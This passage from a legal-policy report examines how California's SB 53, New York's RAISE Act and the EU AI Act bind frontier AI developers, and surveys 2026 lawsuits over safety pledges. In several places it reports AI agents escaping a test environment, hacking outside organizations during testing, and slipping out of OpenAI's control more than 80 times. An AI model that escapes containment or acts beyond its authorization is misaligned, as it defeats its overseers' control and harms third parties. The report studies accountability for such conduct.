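California has gone further than punishing misleading statements. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists it as Chapter 138 of the 2025 statutes.

#### Who the developer is

A "frontier developer" is a person or company that has trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained* notes that this total includes later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

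Suppose Northlight, the imaginary company from earlier, has a subsidiary called Northlight Labs that trains a model above the limit. Labs earns $40 million a year and the rest of the group earns $600 million. Labs is a large frontier developer because the law counts the whole group's revenue, so Northlight cannot escape the stricter rules by putting its researchers in a small company. The revenue of the group's advertising business counts towards the threshold, but that business has trained no models, so it does not become a developer and the duties remain with Labs.

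It is less certain whether the parent is also a developer, but a court might find that it "initiated the training" if it ordered and paid for the training run. The same words could cover a company that hires a contractor to train a model. Read literally, the definition excludes a successor that buys a finished model and never trains one, although a merged company would normally inherit the duties of the developer it absorbed.

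#### The duty to follow its own rules

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, in the words of the digest on CalMatters, and must comply with it. The framework must cover subjects such as the developer's risk thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models internally. The law lets the developer set the thresholds.

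A large developer that ignores its own safety framework now breaks the law as well as its policy. It can still weaken the framework, since the law requires only that it publish a material change and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore adopt a looser rule, release a model under it the next day and explain the change three weeks later.

All frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the day they release a new frontier model. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in it. Google's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro was only experimental would be hard to make under this rule, because the law counts a model as deployed once a developer makes it available to outsiders, unless its main purpose in doing so is to develop or evaluate the model.

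According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

#### False statements

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

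The ban covers more than formal pledges. If a chief executive told an interviewer that the company always follows its framework, and the company did not, ordinary agency law would usually attribute the statement to the company. The state would not have to show that any customer relied on the statement.

#### Penalties and whistleblowers

A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) describes this limit in part. The developer owes the penalty, so an executive who orders a violation isn't personally liable for it.

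The law also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

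SB 53 protects a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities. It might not protect an engineer who maintains the computing cluster, even if she is the first to notice that a model has escaped from a test. If it doesn't, she would have to rely on California's general law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a crime or other violation. Someone who works for an outside labelling firm has no protection under SB 53.

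### New York and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 it does not yet bind anyone. Its definition of a large developer is similar to California's, but it requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers will also have to file a statement, including details of who owns them, with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. No joint pledge requires this disclosure, which would make it easier to see which company operates under a brand.

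The act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general whistleblower law covers former employees and individual independent contractors. A freelance tester in New York may therefore have better protection than one in California.

The European Union's AI Act places its duties on the "provider", the person or body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market "under its own name or trademark". A company that hires a contractor to build its model is therefore the provider if it sells the model as its own. The Act identifies the party by the brand the public sees, whereas California's test is who trained the model. A company that trains a model and keeps it in-house is a developer in California but usually not a provider in Europe.

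Customers can become providers too. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Most fine-tuning uses far less.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound party | Whoever trained the model or started the training | Much the same | Whoever markets the model under its own name |
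| Test for the strictest duties | More than 10^26 operations, and more than $500 million in revenue with affiliates | Much the same | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
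| In force | January 2026 | Due January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

#### The code of practice

Providers can show that they meet the EU's rules by signing a code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but signatories make their promise to the Commission, which checks whether they keep it. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

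Meta still has to obey the act, as does xAI on transparency and copyright, and each has to show the Commission by other means that it complies. Refusing this pledge changes only how a company must prove its compliance, whereas a company that refuses a purely voluntary pledge has no obligations under it.

The EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about testing accidents in which agents hacked outside organizations. Legal experts disagree about whether the act covers these incidents, according to a summary on the page of Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

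### The Midas Project's allegation

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its framework, which describes risk tiers from one to three, in May. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing the tiers for any of them. The Midas Project was especially concerned that the assessment of "loss of control" was missing, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment in July.

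OpenAI answered that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had placed Astra in the framework's highest category for cyber risk. The Midas Project replied that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

OpenAI's promise is looser than the accusation suggests. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of the tiers for loss of control "exploratory". It defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the framework's four categories, so it can't be in breach for failing to assign one there.

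The accusation is stronger on loss of control. In its framework, OpenAI lists this among the risks it "currently" estimates and promises to document the results of its assessments in a report on each model. SB 53 requires a public summary of those assessments. OpenAI probably broke the duty to publish if it did the assessment and left it out of its reports, and it has a more serious problem if it never did the assessment. Either way, it would struggle to argue that the accusation is aimed at the wrong company, because it has already named OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible.

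#### What California did

The official action that followed concerned the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that his office was monitoring the industry's compliance with state law more broadly. He sued in mid-November. The complaint's caption cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance (harm to the community at large) but not SB 53.

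The suit is still partly about promises. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the case reaches a decision, the court may have to determine whether those assurances were factual claims or puffery. A claim of constant monitoring is much easier to prove false than a claim such as "we make ethical decisions".

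Naming the defendants also does not establish which of them is responsible. In the complaint, the state lists the Foundation, the Group and the unnamed parties, then calls them all "OpenAI" and attributes the attack to that collective name. The nonprofit oversees safety under its 2025 memorandum with California, but it may be able to argue that other people ran the tests. The court would then have to decide what each entity did.

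OpenAI faces other state suits. Florida's attorney general sued in June over the safety of ChatGPT and in September asked a judge to bar new models without outside oversight. After that request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had added safeguards. Bot Mutiny reports that the request was still pending in mid-November and that eight more states had sued in October.

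### Lawsuits over promises, agreements and warnings

#### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, alleging that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had promised him in its earliest days that it would remain a nonprofit, develop AI for the benefit of humanity and share its technology openly. He gave it roughly $38 million. He argued that the founders and the organization broke those promises when OpenAI built a for-profit business.

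Much of the evidence in the case consisted of emails among people who were starting an organization together, so it was unclear whether an informal "we" meant that the other founders were promising something to Musk or that all of them, including Musk, were describing a shared plan. It was also disputed who any promise had been made to. A donor may have a claim if he gave money on agreed terms, but the beneficiary of a charity is the public, whose interest the state's attorney general normally protects. Attorney General Bonta declined to join Musk's suit in 2025. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who refused that year to halt OpenAI's restructuring, thought it debatable whether the emails had created a contract or a charitable trust.

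In May 2026 a jury in Oakland rejected Musk's $150 billion suit, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). One of OpenAI's defences was that Musk had waited too long to sue, so the verdict does not establish that the founders promised nothing. The case still shows the risk of relying on old emails instead of a signed document such as the memorandum with California.

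#### The antitrust suit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026 on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They want a court to find that loose statements amounted to an illegal agreement, much as Musk had to persuade a court that loose statements amounted to a promise. As reported by Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs say the companies coordinated mainly on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed. They argue that a slower industry gives subscribers less for their money.

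American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, even if the agreement is unwritten. In a 1984 case the Supreme Court looked for "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", which is close to Gilbert's joint commitment. Four executives endorsing the same plan on the same day might seem to meet that standard.

The reported statements express readiness to support a slowdown but don't commit anyone to one. None sets a date, a limit on training or a consequence for leaving. Amodei also wrote that it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled talks between companies, which suggests he did not think the companies had already reached an agreement. The plaintiffs will probably need evidence of private discussions, because courts don't infer a conspiracy merely from competitors behaving alike.

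The plaintiffs also cite "Pacing the Frontier", the July staff statement. This is weaker evidence, because antitrust law generally protects joint requests to the government. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to companies seeking regulation from Congress or the White House, or to a company slowing down on its own.

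The suit is at an early stage, but it already gives companies a reason to prefer separate promises to collective ones. Labs that each promise to test their own models face less legal risk than labs that promise one another not to train. However, each lab's main reason for not stopping is that the others might continue, and separate promises to test don't address that concern.

#### The suit to freeze frontier AI

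On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop the development of the most advanced models. Bot Mutiny lists the defendants as Anthropic PBC, Google LLC, Meta Platforms, OpenAI Group PBC, the OpenAI Foundation and two companies called SpaceX Super Intelligence, one an LLC and the other a corporation. Because the plaintiffs sued both OpenAI entities and both SpaceX ones, they do not have to guess which entity in each group is responsible. They did not sue Alphabet, Google's parent.

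The nonprofits argue that practices such as building self-improving AI, or releasing systems that can escape their developers' control, are unlawful under California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance. They do not claim that anyone broke a pledge. The unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023, so the claim has some chance, though linking the spending to a particular company's models may be difficult.

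Executives' warnings are an important part of the case, and the plaintiffs quote Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" and Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. These are personal predictions, and Altman made his several months before OpenAI existed. They may help show that the people now running the companies knew of the danger, but they can't show that a company promised to avoid it. By mid-November no court had ruled on the suit.

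### Whether legal exposure teaches companies to promise less

A company can be caught breaking a specific promise, but probably not a promise to be responsible. The Hewlett-Packard decision gives companies a reason to use vague language, and the November suit may lead executives to stop talking about risk. If lawyers respond by removing every specific sentence from a pledge, the public could know less than it did when pledges had no legal force.

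There is some evidence that this happens. Meta gave legal uncertainty as a reason for not signing the European code. OpenAI now has two frameworks, and when it published the newer one, it explained that one was written for "specific regulatory obligations" and the other includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". Keeping them separate makes it easier to argue that the law doesn't enforce the more ambitious one. SB 53 also lets each company write the rules it must obey. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are", Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini.

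But companies were weakening their promises before they faced much legal risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study from the month before SB 53 took effect, found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. The median company scored 20% on risk governance, while a company that adopted the industry's best practice on each criterion would have scored 75%. Competition and cost are more likely to explain most of that gap than fear of a California fine. Anthropic gave competition as one reason for dropping its promise to pause.

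Some companies have responded to the law by retreating, but OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed, after the Hugging Face hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It had an obvious interest in repairing its reputation. It may also have preferred a law to its own pledge because a law would bind its competitors too.

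The objection is therefore strongest against laws that only punish broken promises, such as Section 5, under which a company can reduce its legal exposure by saying less. SB 53 requires large developers to state their risk thresholds, but they can set them so high that no model reaches them. A legislature could prevent this by setting the thresholds itself, though it might choose them badly in a field that changes every few months.

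The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for counting as large under the law. A developer that rewrites its whole framework to avoid a violation is probably more worried about the lawsuits and headlines that would follow than about the fine.
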